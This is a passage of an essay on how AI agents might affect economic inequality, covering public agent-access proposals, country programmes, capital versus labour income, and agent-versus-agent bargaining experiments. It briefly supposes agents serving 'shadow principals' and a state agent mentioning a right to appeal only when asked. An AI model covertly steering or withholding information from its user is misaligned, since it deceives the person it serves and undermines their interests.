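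Agents could also make it easier for people to act together. Krier imagines 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting a factory's pollution. If the pollution costs each resident $50, no resident would hire a lawyer over it alone, but together they have $500,000 at stake.

### Who gets the money back

Lower overcharges would tend to narrow the gap because spending is more evenly spread than stock ownership. Van Loo reports that the top 20% of American households own more than 85% of corporate equity, while most consumer spending comes from the other 80%. Suppose the bottom 80% do 60% of the spending, and firms collect $100 less in overcharges, all of which would have gone to shareholders. The bottom 80% would save $60 as customers and lose at most $15 as shareholders, for a net gain of at least $45 at the expense of the top 20%.

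How much this could change overall inequality is uncertain. Van Loo cites an estimate by Joshua Gans and colleagues that removing market power would reduce the top fifth's share of income from 64% to 61%. Markovits, Richman and Van Loo (2022) quote a bolder claim from Van Loo's earlier work, that eliminating overcharge could possibly bring income inequality close to its lowest level in a hundred years. The Gans estimate seems a better guide, but agents alone would probably have a smaller effect, because they can find a cheaper seller but can't do much where there is little choice, such as in a town with only one hospital.

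Customers might not keep the whole saving either. A gym that profits from members who forget to cancel can offer a low joining price, and it may raise that price once agents start cancelling on time. If only some members have agents, the gym also has a reason to charge the rest more. The gap could therefore widen unless the people who now lose most from inattention are among those who use agents.

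The internet is a discouraging precedent. Many economists expected easy online comparison to eliminate price differences for the same product, and it largely didn't. Sellers learned to make prices harder to compare. In one study that Van Loo cites, online sellers of computer accessories obscured shipping fees and other information, and could charge about 6% more than the competitive price. An agent can keep adding up hidden fees after a person would give up, but sellers will presumably look for ways to confuse agents too.

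### Help that doesn't require beating anyone

An agent that is good enough to fill in a form may still lose to a better one when the two compete, as in a negotiation. Optimists can reply that much of what people need doesn't involve competition. A parent who qualifies for a child benefit gets the same payment whether or not a richer neighbour has a better agent, and a tenant doesn't need to beat anyone to have a lease explained or to compare published prices. Sharp and colleagues think agents designed for the public good could fill in forms and seek out entitlements without being asked, which would reduce paperwork that disproportionately burdens people on lower incomes.

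This is a good reply for benefits that go to everyone who qualifies, but not for those in short supply. If 500 families apply for one subsidized flat, agents can improve every application and 499 families will still miss out. The labour market already has this problem. Shahidi and colleagues report that easier applications have led to congestion, with many firms receiving several times as many as in previous years. An applicant may now need an agent just to keep up.

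The reply also fails when the other side resists. An insurance claim starts as a form but becomes a contest once the insurer disputes it. Companies can also block customers' agents. Amazon has blocked ChatGPT's shopping research tool, and Bank of America has emailed customers warning that third-party tools are a security risk. Van Loo describes how a legal threat can stop a small developer even when the company's case is weak, because fighting it would take years and a lot of money. Cheap independent agents may be the easiest to shut out.

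A free agent may serve the goals of developers, platforms and advertisers as well as those of its user. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these other parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. A shop's agent could fill in forms perfectly and still steer its user away from a cheaper rival. Paying more doesn't guarantee an agent that puts its user first, but people who can't afford to pay have fewer alternatives.

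Krier expects competition to solve this, because users can switch easily and will abandon agents that don't serve them. That may be true of failures users notice, but someone whose agent never shows her a cheaper offer has no obvious reason to leave.

Krier also concedes that wealth affects bargains even when bargaining is cheap. In his example, a poor farmer sells a rich factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs cash now. A good agent could tell the farmer what the right is worth, but it couldn't give him the savings to wait for a better offer.

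## The case for a guaranteed public floor

Cheap agents narrow the gap only if they're good enough, and companies have no obligation to make them that good. A third group of writers therefore thinks the outcome depends on government. They want a public floor, a minimum level of agent access that government guarantees by running a service or paying for a private one.

Frazier draws on earlier technologies, noting that rural Americans waited decades for electricity and that millions of people still lack adequate broadband. The comparison may exaggerate the danger, since electricity and broadband usually need a wire to every house, while an agent can run on a phone and connection that most people already have. Still, a useful service can take a long time to reach the customers who are least profitable to serve.

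### Agent access as a matter of justice

Sharp and colleagues discuss a version called "universal basic agency". It draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things people need whatever they want out of life, such as basic liberties, opportunities and income. An agent might qualify, because the same agent can help one person start a business and another care for a sick parent. If so, every citizen would be entitled to one. People would have to be able to get and use an agent good enough to make a real difference, so just having agents on sale wouldn't be enough. Some people could still have better agents or more of them.

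This argument gets stronger if agents become hard to do without. Sharp and colleagues warn that governments may start designing public services around agents, which would put people without one at a disadvantage. O'Malley expects agents to become as normal as smartphones, which he thinks people can hardly function without today.

Rawls's own theory doesn't fit a floor especially well, though. He thought inequalities in income and wealth were justified only if they benefited the worst-off as much as possible, which is a harder test than everyone having enough. He was stricter still about politics, where he wanted citizens to have roughly equal chances of influence. Contests between agents resemble politics because one side's gain is the other's loss. So a Rawlsian might think a guaranteed minimum is enough for help with forms but not for lawsuits. Income is also already on his list of primary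 goods, and a critic could say that government should give people money and let them decide whether to buy an agent.

### Tokens, compute and a public agent

Frazier's proposal, the Token Floor, is the most specific. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified AI providers. Every American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to spend on any certified model. Maria, the taqueria owner in his example, could use one provider for legal help and another for translation. The money would come either from a charge on the revenue of large frontier-model companies or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidizes broadband.

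Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested "universal basic compute", which Frazier describes as a monthly slice of a future model, GPT-7, for every citizen. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Altman said people could use their slice, resell it or donate it. The right to resell makes it different from Frazier's allowance. People short of money would be the most likely to sell, which would leave them with a small income and no agent. But a share of computing power would hold its value in a shortage, when a fixed sum of money would buy fewer tokens.

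Frazier objects that a single private company would control the supply. He also rejects Mark Zuckerberg's proposal to spread the benefits of advanced AI through an auction system, because an auction doesn't guarantee anyone anything.

Government could instead offer a public option, an agent of its own that competes with private ones. Sharp and colleagues cite two early proposals for public AI infrastructure, the Public AI Network's *Public AI* (2024) and the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025). A public agent wouldn't need to earn commissions on what its users buy, whereas Meta plans to earn them through Muse. Switzerland already has one of the necessary parts, an open-weight model called Apertus, which its two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. But a model also needs tools, memory and computing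 power before it can get a user a refund, and someone has to pay for these. Sharp and colleagues note that governments have a mixed record of running digital services. A later government can also close a service, as happened to IRS Direct File, the free American tax-filing service.

### What a floor would cost

ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, is a convenient benchmark for the cost of a public floor because it's OpenAI's cheapest plan that includes an agent. Subscriptions for all 260 million American adults would cost $62.4 billion a year. In 2026 the GSA, which buys for US federal agencies, negotiated 50% off ChatGPT for 27 months. The same discount would reduce the cost of a floor to $31.2 billion a year.

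| Who gets a subscription | Adults | At $240 a year | At half price |
|---|---|---|---|
| All US adults | 260 million | $62.4 billion | $31.2 billion |
| The poorer half | 130 million | $31.2 billion | $15.6 billion |
| The poorest fifth | 52 million | $12.5 billion | $6.2 billion |

At the margins Evans reported, half price would barely cover the cost of running the models, so a much larger discount seems unlikely unless computing gets cheaper. Paying only for what people use would save money if many people hardly used their allowance. A basic plan may not be enough, as O'Malley found, but giving every adult the $100 plan would cost $312 billion a year.

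The Universal Service Fund, by far the smaller of Frazier's two funding sources, spends roughly $8 billion a year. Using all of it for agents would cover the poorest fifth at half price and not much more, and would end existing phone and broadband subsidies. A charge on AI companies could raise more, but at a rate of 5% the companies would need $624 billion in revenue to fund the half-price version for everyone. They would probably pass some of the charge on to customers, so firms that buy a lot of tokens would help pay for other people's basic agents.

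A free subscription worth $240 would slightly narrow the relative income gap, even without counting the benefits of using the agent, because $240 is 0.8% of a $30,000 income and 0.08% of a $300,000 one. But much of the money would go to people who already pay for the plan, and their access wouldn't change.

### What governments have tried

Malta has come closest to covering a whole population. Any citizen or resident aged 14 or over who completes a course of about two hours gets a free year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal Copilot (Government of Malta, *Malta first in the world*, 2026). More than 29,000 people signed up in the first seven weeks (The Malta Independent, *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme*, 2026). By early November, about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished the course (Illum, *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba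 informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*). Quartz (2026) put the population at roughly 574,250, so about 5.6% had qualified for a free subscription after almost six months.

Sign-ups had slowed from about 4,000 a week to little more than 1,000. The course may put off some of the people with the most to gain, though it may also teach those who take it to use the tools better. At the retail price, 32,000 subscriptions would cost about $7.7 million. The government refuses to publish its agreement with OpenAI, so nobody outside the deal can check what Malta pays. The minister offered to show it to one opposition MP in confidence.

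It's also doubtful how much of this counts as access to agents, since Dots weren't available in Malta until December 2026. If Malta's free subscriptions match the retail plan, they provided a better chatbot at first and added an agent after seven months. The first subscriptions expire in May 2027.

Other countries have smaller programmes. Singapore gives adult citizens six months of premium AI tools if they attend one of more than 200 courses, according to *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* (Tan, 2026). This scheme is the most like Frazier's because the tools come from several suppliers, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Malaysia is offering free AI subscriptions to 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, according to *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (The Star, 2026).

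Estonia has concentrated on schools. From August 2025 its AI Leap programme gave every upper secondary teacher free premium versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, and Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that 71% had activated their accounts by March 2026. More than 20,000 students now have ChatGPT Edu, according to OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries*. *Estonia Expands AI in Schools With ChatGPT Edu Rollout* puts the 2026 budget at €6 million. The state pays half, according to Ülemiste City, a business district that donated to the programme. In *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the Ministry of Education and Research planned for 58,000 students and 5,000 teachers by autumn 2026, which works out at about €95 per person, including training.

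The results so far are mixed. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education, describes a survey in which Estonian teachers estimated that AI saved them an average of 1.8 hours a week. The programme's own study app got an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 students. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a writer who interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers at five schools describes a wide gap between the schools. At some of them, people didn't know how to create an account. Providing AI equally had evidently not led to equal use, even within one small country's school system.

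In the same report, OpenAI warned that activated accounts, usage and satisfaction aren't evidence of learning, and advised governments to require independent evaluations that suppliers can't refuse. A public floor for agents should be evaluated the same way, because take-up in Malta can't show whether anyone's bills fell or income rose, which is what matters for inequality.

### Changing the contest

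A public floor has a weakness in contests because the other side can upgrade its own agent in response. If the floor raised a tenant's agent from quality 1 to 2 while her landlord's stayed at 3, the landlord's chance of winning under the contest formula would fall from 75% to 60%. If he then upgraded to quality 6, his chance would return to 75%, despite the extra spending by both him and the taxpayer.

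He probably wouldn't go that far. If quality 3 was his most profitable choice at the start, and each extra unit of quality costs the same, the formula implies that his best response to the floor is a quality of about 3.7. He would then win 65% of the time, and the tenant would keep about two-thirds of her gain from the floor.

Matching would go further by having both sides in a dispute use agents of similar capability. If the facts favored neither side, the tenant would then have a 50% chance of winning. Matching seems feasible where somebody controls the venue. An online small-claims court, for example, could give both parties the same agent. Elsewhere, the landlord could get around this by having a stronger agent plan his case and pass the plan to the permitted one.

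Someone would also have to measure capability. Sharp and colleagues suggest comparing free and premium agents on standard tasks, and agents of different tiers in controlled strategic interactions, which would be a start. They also warn that caps on agent power could hold back innovation. Suing afterwards would also be hard, because the harm from a weaker agent can build up over many small dealings, none of them clearly wrongful.

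Another remedy is to give users control of their agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar argue for this in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025), because agents controlled by the dominant platforms would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. Pattison and colleagues, who include Kolt and Lazar, propose rules for how platforms should treat user-controlled agents. Under these rules, anyone entitled to use a service could ordinarily send an authenticated agent to use it for them. The agent would have to declare its purpose and whom it represents, and the platform would have to disclose how it treats agents. A platform could still restrict an agent to prevent a concrete harm, but only by the least restrictive means available.

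In an old case, *eBay v. Bidder's Edge*, a US court barred an auction aggregator whose software produced about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Under the last of the proposed rules, eBay might have had to try limiting the traffic before blocking it. It is even harder to call an agent a burden if it visits a shop about as often as its user would.

These rules would cost taxpayers very little, and they would make any public floor more valuable, since a free agent is useless in a shop that blocks it. But they would help rich people's agents just as much. They also can't guarantee that an agent will act in its user's interests, a problem that Pattison and colleagues acknowledge nobody has reliably solved.

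### Dependence on one supplier

Sharp and colleagues warn that guaranteeing access through a single provider could weaken competition and make inequality worse. US federal agencies have already seen prices change. Under OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire US federal workforce*, each participating agency paid $1 for a year. The GSA's next agreement charges by use, at half price. That is still a good discount, but it costs much more than $1, and an agency whose staff have come to rely on the service will find it hard to refuse the new terms.

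Frazier's answer is to let people spend their tokens with any certified provider. This is clearly better than a contract with one company, but agents may be harder to leave than chatbots. A user who switches providers leaves behind her old agent's records of her lease, her bank's usual practices and last year's dispute with her insurer. People probably need to be able to transfer these records as well as their tokens.

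A country could build its own agent to avoid depending on foreign suppliers, but that carries risks too. AI Leap commissioned the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics to assess the risks of its study app. The Centre warned that suppliers could raise prices or suffer outages, but also that a domestic alternative might be less capable and less secure than a foreign cloud service.

### A floor that falls behind

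Frontier models improve faster than legislatures change programmes. As an illustration, if the quality of the best agents doubled every year, the frontier agent would be 2^L times as good as a public agent that lagged it by L years. With a lag of six months, the frontier agent would win 59% of otherwise evenly matched contests against the public one. With a lag of two years, it would win 80%.

So within a few years, a law that named a particular model would do little for people in contests. A token allowance avoids part of the problem because people can spend it on the newest certified model, but they may run out sooner if better models cost more per token or if the tasks worth delegating get longer. Government could instead define the floor relative to the frontier, for example by promising an agent no more than six months behind, but it would then have to accept an unpredictable cost.

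The lag matters much less for forms, because an agent that can fill one in correctly in 2026 will still be able to in 2028, unless the form changes. Sharp and colleagues leave open what level of quality would make a meaningful baseline, and the right level may differ between forms and lawsuits.

### Whose agent it is

Many of the people who most need help need it to challenge the state, for example to appeal a benefits decision or fight a deportation. If the state supplies the agent, the state could use it to discourage these challenges or to collect what people tell it about their income and health. The agent might, for example, mention the right to appeal only when asked, and its user would never find out.

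The usual reply is that the government should pay for agents but not provide them, just as legal aid pays private lawyers who then oppose the government. Frazier's tokens work this way. But someone has to certify the providers, and a government could refuse to certify an agent that caused it too much trouble. An independent certifier with published criteria would reduce this risk, and so would letting people spend their allowance on computing power for an open-weight model they choose.

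Users would still face outside influence if agents were left to companies. The Tartu assessment raised the concern that a foreign supplier's app might promote values at odds with Estonia's. Visak, who leads AI Leap, said in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the market and private companies would steer AI if Estonia didn't. That argument is reasonable for a school curriculum, but it's less reassuring for an adult's private adviser, which the user might want neither the state nor companies to steer.

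### Cash instead of agents

One objection to free subscriptions is that some people need other things more. Someone with $240 can buy a year of ChatGPT Plus or fix her car, so the subscription is at best as good as the money. A bulk discount weakens this objection a little. If the government pays $120 for each subscription, everyone who values an agent at more than $120 is better off with the subscription than with $120 in cash.

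Supporters of a floor can also argue that agents pay for themselves. In the invented example of the household with a $30,000 income, a good agent brought in $1,200 a year, five times the cost of the subscription. But with a return that high, it's odd that the household hasn't already bought one. It may never have tried an agent, or may not trust one, and a free year like Malta's would deal with either problem. People who found the agent worthwhile could then pay for it themselves. Or the household may not have $20 to spare, in which case giving it cash would also work.

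A better argument for a permanent floor is that one person's agent can protect other people. A company that stops overcharging because enough customers have agents may also stop overcharging those who have none. People don't usually consider this benefit to strangers when deciding whether to subscribe, so too few would buy agents even if everyone could afford them. This effect wouldn't apply to lawsuits or other one-off disputes, and its size is unknown.

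Giving everyone a subscription is harder to defend. Most of the $62.4 billion would go to subscriptions for people who could buy their own, while the same sum would provide $1,200 in cash for every adult in the poorest fifth. People would spend the cash on rent, groceries and repairs, whereas subscriptions would send tens of billions of public dollars a year to a few AI companies. Unless competition kept those companies' profits down, some of the money meant to narrow the gap would go to their shareholders.

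## The case that ownership of capital matters more than access

Suppose a government gave every adult the same excellent agent. An insurer with 100 claims handlers could still replace half of them with agents. The pay it saved would go to its shareholders, unless competition forced it to cut its prices. The 50 people who lost their jobs would still have the same agent as the shareholders, but without shares in the insurer they would receive none of the extra profit.

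### Income moves from wages to owners

In *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* (2026), the Australian politician and economist Andrew Leigh accepts that AI may narrow pay gaps, since it has helped novices most in workplace experiments. But he argues that when AI takes over a worker's task, part of the income from that task moves from labour to capital, so total income inequality could rise even as pay becomes more equal. He also worries about who will own the AI. Factories bought their own electrical machinery, but many firms now rent AI from a few suppliers, which could collect fees from the whole economy.

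If Evans is right that models will become low-margin infrastructure, those tolls will be low and the gains will go to other companies or to customers. It's easier to predict that owners as a group will gain than to predict which owners will.

Ownership is extremely concentrated. Trammell and Patel report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of household-owned public stock in 2023, while the bottom half owned 1%. If $100 moved from wages to dividends, the top 1% would get about $54 of it and the bottom half about $1.

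Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two scenarios in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (Barr, 2026). In one, a few firms dominate because data and computing power improve their models, which then help to develop the next ones, and most of the returns go to those firms' owners. In the other, AI becomes a cheap commodity and the gains are widespread. Barr said it was impossible to predict which was more likely.

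Paul Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that the shift from labour to capital has already begun, because spending on AI is crowding out housing and manufacturing. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory that cost the same, so demand for labour falls. He expects slower wage growth, and conceivably falling real wages, but probably not mass unemployment. The effect on wages could fade if the building boom ended, but the owners would still have the data centres.

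The labour share is the part of national income that workers receive in wages and benefits. In the United States it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to official data in Autor and Kausik (2026), *Resolving the automation paradox*. Some economists doubt that it fell at all. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said on Patel's podcast that one study found no decline after applying the same accounting rules throughout.

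Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, because a smaller share of a larger economy can be worth more. Autor and Kausik estimate that a 1% fall in the US labour share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) would raise average wages by 2.4%. On those figures, income from capital would rise by about 5%, so workers would be better off but fall further behind owners. The estimate assumes competitive markets. If the labour share fell because a few AI suppliers had market power, as Leigh fears, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too.

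### The IMF model

In the International Monetary Fund working paper *AI Adoption and Inequality*, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) modelled how AI could narrow wage gaps while widening wealth gaps. They used survey data on 28,588 British employees from 2016 to 2020, and matched each person's occupation to an index of how well AI can replicate the abilities it needs. They classed the highest-scoring occupations, covering up to 30% of all hours worked, as exposed to AI. Roughly 60% of workers at the 90th income percentile were in these occupations, compared with 15% at the 10th, whereas earlier automation had mostly affected low-paid routine work. The high earners also had the most wealth, and kept more of it in assets such as shares.

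The model treats each percentile of the income distribution as a separate sector of the economy. Each sector's output comes from many tasks, and capital performs a fraction α of them. The wage in a sector is

w = (1 − α) × (η / l) × Y

where Y is the output of the whole economy, η is the sector's weight in it and l is the amount of labour in the sector. In the main version, η and l stay fixed, so AI affects wages in two ways. It raises α, which lowers the wage, and it raises Y, which increases it.

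In that version, output grows by 10.6%, so wages rise by 10.6% in a sector that loses no tasks to AI. In a sector where workers' share of tasks falls from 60% to 50%, wages are multiplied by (0.50 / 0.60) × 1.106, a cut of about 8%. High earners are more likely to work in sectors like the second, so wage inequality falls.

In the model, wealth inequality rises because firms need more capital to do the extra tasks. The supply of capital doesn't fully keep up with demand, even in the long run, so the return on capital goes up. Most of that gain goes to the high earners whose wages fell, and for those with the highest incomes, it more than makes up for the lost wages.

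| Change in the model | Past automation | AI, main version | AI also makes some workers more productive | Firms choose how much AI to adopt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage Gini (points) | +2.05 | −1.73 | −0.22 | −3.91 |
| Wealth Gini (points) | +6.89 | +7.18 | +7.16 | +13.67 |
| Capital's share of income (points) | +5.5 | +5.5 | +5.5 | +10.2 |
| Output | +9.6% | +10.6% | +10.6% | +20.7% |
| Average wage | +0.2% | +0.2% | +0.2% | −0.5% |

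A point here is 0.01 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. Owners get almost all of the extra output in every version. The fall in wage inequality is much less certain. It nearly disappears in the third column, because AI complements many high-paid jobs as well as taking over some of their tasks. Both effects are larger in the last column, because firms save the most by automating expensive workers.

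Rockall and colleagues could not know how far AI would raise capital's share, so in the main version of their model they assumed it would add 5.5 points between 2014 and 2048, the same amount they attribute to automation between 1980 and 2014. Workers in the model can't change occupation and AI creates no new kinds of job, so the model may underestimate wages.

In this model, everyone has access to equally good agents, yet the wealth Gini rises by 7 points.

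### What if AI could do all the work?

Trammell and Patel consider a much more extreme case. They argue that in the past, rich people couldn't increase capital's share of income just by saving more, because capital needed workers. A delivery firm with two drivers gains little from a third van, and the more vans it has, the more it will pay for another driver.

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly firms switch between capital and labour when their relative prices change. Suppose capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If firms respond by using 5% more capital per worker, capital's income falls 5.5% relative to labour's (0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945). If they use 20% more, it rises 8% (0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08). Capital's relative income rises when the elasticity is above about 1, and most estimates are below that. Trammell and Patel expect advanced AI and robotics to push it above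 1, because self-driving vans, for example, don't need drivers. Capital's share of income would then grow as capital accumulated, eventually approaching 100%, and nearly everything would belong to the people who were richest at the start and their heirs.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. For capital to grow without limit, its return must always exceed what savers require plus what they lose as machines wear out or become obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, the return has to stay above 33% forever. But he finds it plausible that capital's share could rise from 30% to 40% or even 70%, which would be more than enough to widen the gap.

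Other replies question whether people would stop paying for human work. Imas describes a scenario in which labour keeps its share of income because customers want a human to provide part of a service, such as a doctor who delivers a diagnosis in person. He doesn't predict this, because there is too little data on how much people would pay for human involvement. In one of his experiments, people valued a unique art print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell agrees that such preferences could in theory keep the labour share high, but he doubts they will, partly because AI will also produce new things to buy. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) raises a different possibility, quoting a thought experiment in which capital becomes so abundant that, like air, it has no price, and its share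 of income falls to zero.

Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* questions whether it would matter who owned the robots if they could give everyone everything, and doubts that today's property rights would survive such a change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* likewise says that one of the essay's unstated assumptions is that property will be respected indefinitely, at any scale.

These are good objections to a forecast for the 22nd century, but they are much weaker against the claim that labour's share of income could fall by five percentage points in the next few decades, while people still pay rent and courts still enforce share ownership.

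### Taxing capital or sharing it

Equal access to agents wouldn't solve this problem, so people who worry about ownership tend to propose other remedies. Trammell and Patel favour a progressive global tax on capital. Albrecht objects that people would save less, which would leave workers with less capital to work with and lower wages. Rockall and colleagues simulated a 15% capital tax, with the revenue shared equally among households. It lowered the wealth Gini by 3.7 points and left the lowest-income workers better off, but it also cut output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%. Those losses are larger than the gains from AI in the same model.

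Imas discussed an alternative with Patel called "universal basic capital", which would give everyone shares. He thinks property rights would leave people less dependent on whoever is in power than a monthly payment would. Choosing the shares is difficult because today's leading AI company might be worthless in ten years. Trammell suggested on the same podcast that the government could fund the purchases with a broad tax.

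Shares also take a long time to pay off. If the government bought each adult $240 of shares a year instead of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, and the shares returned 5%, the first year's purchase would earn $12 a year. After 20 years of purchases, with returns reinvested, each adult would have about $7,900, earning nearly $400 a year. An agent that recovered $1,200 a year in benefits and overcharges, as in the earlier invented example, would do far more for a poor household. Unequal access could therefore be cheaper to fix than unequal ownership, even if ownership is the bigger cause of inequality.

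### Comparing the size of the two effects

Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year in wages, spends all of it and owns no shares. Its weak agent makes it overpay by 2% on negotiated purchases, about what one experiment with bargaining agents found. If negotiated purchases are a fifth of its spending, it loses 0.4% of its income, or $200 a year.

Suppose instead that labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 55%. If total income stays the same and all wages fall in proportion, the household loses 5/60 of its pay, or about $4,170 a year. That is roughly 20 times the loss from the weak agent.

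Total income would probably grow. Under the IMF model's averages, the household's pay would rise by $100 a year. With the same growth and an unchanged labour share, it would rise by 10.6%, or $5,300. The household would therefore be $5,200 a year worse off than if labour had kept its share, even though its pay never fell. This comparison is fair for judging the effects on inequality, but it overstates the harm if the economy could only have grown that much by using more capital.

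The household starts overpaying as soon as sellers have better agents, whereas a 5.5-point fall in labour's share over 34 years takes only about 0.3% of pay in the first year. In this example, unequal access costs the household more in the first year, but the ownership effect becomes larger during the second.

Whether ownership or access matters more also depends on whose incomes are being compared. If two nurses own no shares and all wages fall by the same percentage, a lower labour share doesn't change the relative gap between their incomes, but a difference in how capable their agents are does. The gap between either nurse and a major shareholder depends much more on ownership of capital.

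### Better agents raise the return on wealth

Access and ownership can also reinforce each other. Suppose AI raises the ordinary return on investments from 5% to 6%, and an expensive agent adds another half a percentage point. Someone with $5 million gains $50,000 a year from the first change and $25,000 from the second, before paying for the agent. Someone with no savings gains nothing from either. After 30 years, the fortune would be 33% larger than at 5% with the higher ordinary return alone, and 53% larger with the agent as well.

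Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for investment advice will eventually get equally good advice. But richer people can afford larger budgets, so they could keep earning more.

Ownership can also limit what an agent can do. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies' share of US corporate equity has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Most small savers can't invest in these companies directly, however good their agents are. AI might help by making it easier to value the companies or pool small savings, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap in returns would disappear entirely.

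### When access would matter more

Access could still matter more than ownership, most obviously if labour's share of income held steady, either because people kept paying for human work or because capital and labour remained hard to substitute. Access would also matter more if ownership were widespread. If every household held the same amount of stock, each would receive an equal part of any income that shifted from wages to dividends, and differences between their agents would be one of the main remaining reasons for some to pull ahead.

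If neither of those happened, agents would have to affect much more than shopping. A weak agent would have to overpay by about 42% on that negotiated fifth of the household's spending to cost it $4,170, as much as the five-point fall in labour's share. Pay is a more plausible source of such a loss. A worker whose agent negotiated a salary 5% too low would lose $2,500 a year, more than half of that amount. If the same agent also lost her a rent dispute and an insurance claim, her total loss could easily exceed $4,170.

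Access would dominate only if the quality of an agent also kept mattering as all agents improved. In the Forethought essay, Trammell suggests that the evidence may decide a lawsuit once both sides have spent enough, while the biggest spender may almost always win a war. Access is more likely to dominate if bargaining over pay, rent and claims is more like war than a lawsuit in this respect.

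## Do stronger agents take value from weaker ones?

Several experiments since 2025 have measured how much money moves from one side of a deal to the other when one side's agent uses a more capable model. The side with the weaker agent usually gets worse terms, and its loss ranges from about 1% to 14% of the price. In some experiments, the model seems to matter less than the user's instructions.

### A market with two grades of agent

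Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each person got $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Their answers became the agent's instructions. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat software, and nobody could step in.

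The company ran four versions of the market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The deals in one of the all-Opus versions were real, and people later handed over the goods. Agents in that version made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

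Anthropic compared prices for the same items across the four versions and estimated that Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, or about 13% and 12% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, the same buyer's agent paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The average person in the real market made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having Haiku instead of Opus would cost them about $14 on roughly $116 of trading.

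When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the price averaged $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both sides had Opus, as they would under capability matching. That 30% difference probably overstates the effect of unequal agents on price, because the two averages cover different items. Even the smaller estimates compare only completed trades, so they would overstate how much Opus agents gained by haggling if those agents were also better at choosing which deals to pursue.

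Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Some of these may have been sales that a Haiku user would otherwise have made, which would be another transfer. Others may have been matches that a weaker agent would have missed, which would leave both sides better off. The experiment can't show how many deals were of each kind.

People with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This sample is too small to show much, since at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant.

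Still, the result casts some doubt on Krier's expectation that users will abandon agents that serve them badly. These participants saw their results from all four markets side by side, while a real customer would see only one.

The participants were volunteers who mostly traded small items with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. Agents that work for companies might bargain much harder.

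### Weak sellers lose more than weak buyers

In Project Deal, buyers and sellers lost about the same amount by having a weak agent. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger difference between the two. Nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and real estate, each playing both buyer and seller against every other model. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and had a budget, and only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost.

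The strong model was DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. The weak ones were GPT-3.5, from 2022, and two small Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The table shows how prices changed when one side had a weak agent, compared with when both sides used DeepSeek-R1.

| Weak agent | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Lost revenue when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
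| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

Weak buyers lost little because DeepSeek-R1 gave only small discounts as a seller. When DeepSeek-R1 was also the buyer, it got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. GPT-3.5 got about half as much, 3.0%, but the difference was only 3.1% of the retail price. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, DeepSeek-R1 got an average discount of 17.4%.

These percentages are shares of the price, so the seller loses a larger share of her profit. A dealer who buys a car for $16,000 and normally sells it for $20,000 makes $4,000. If she sells it for 7% less, she loses $1,400, or 35% of her profit.

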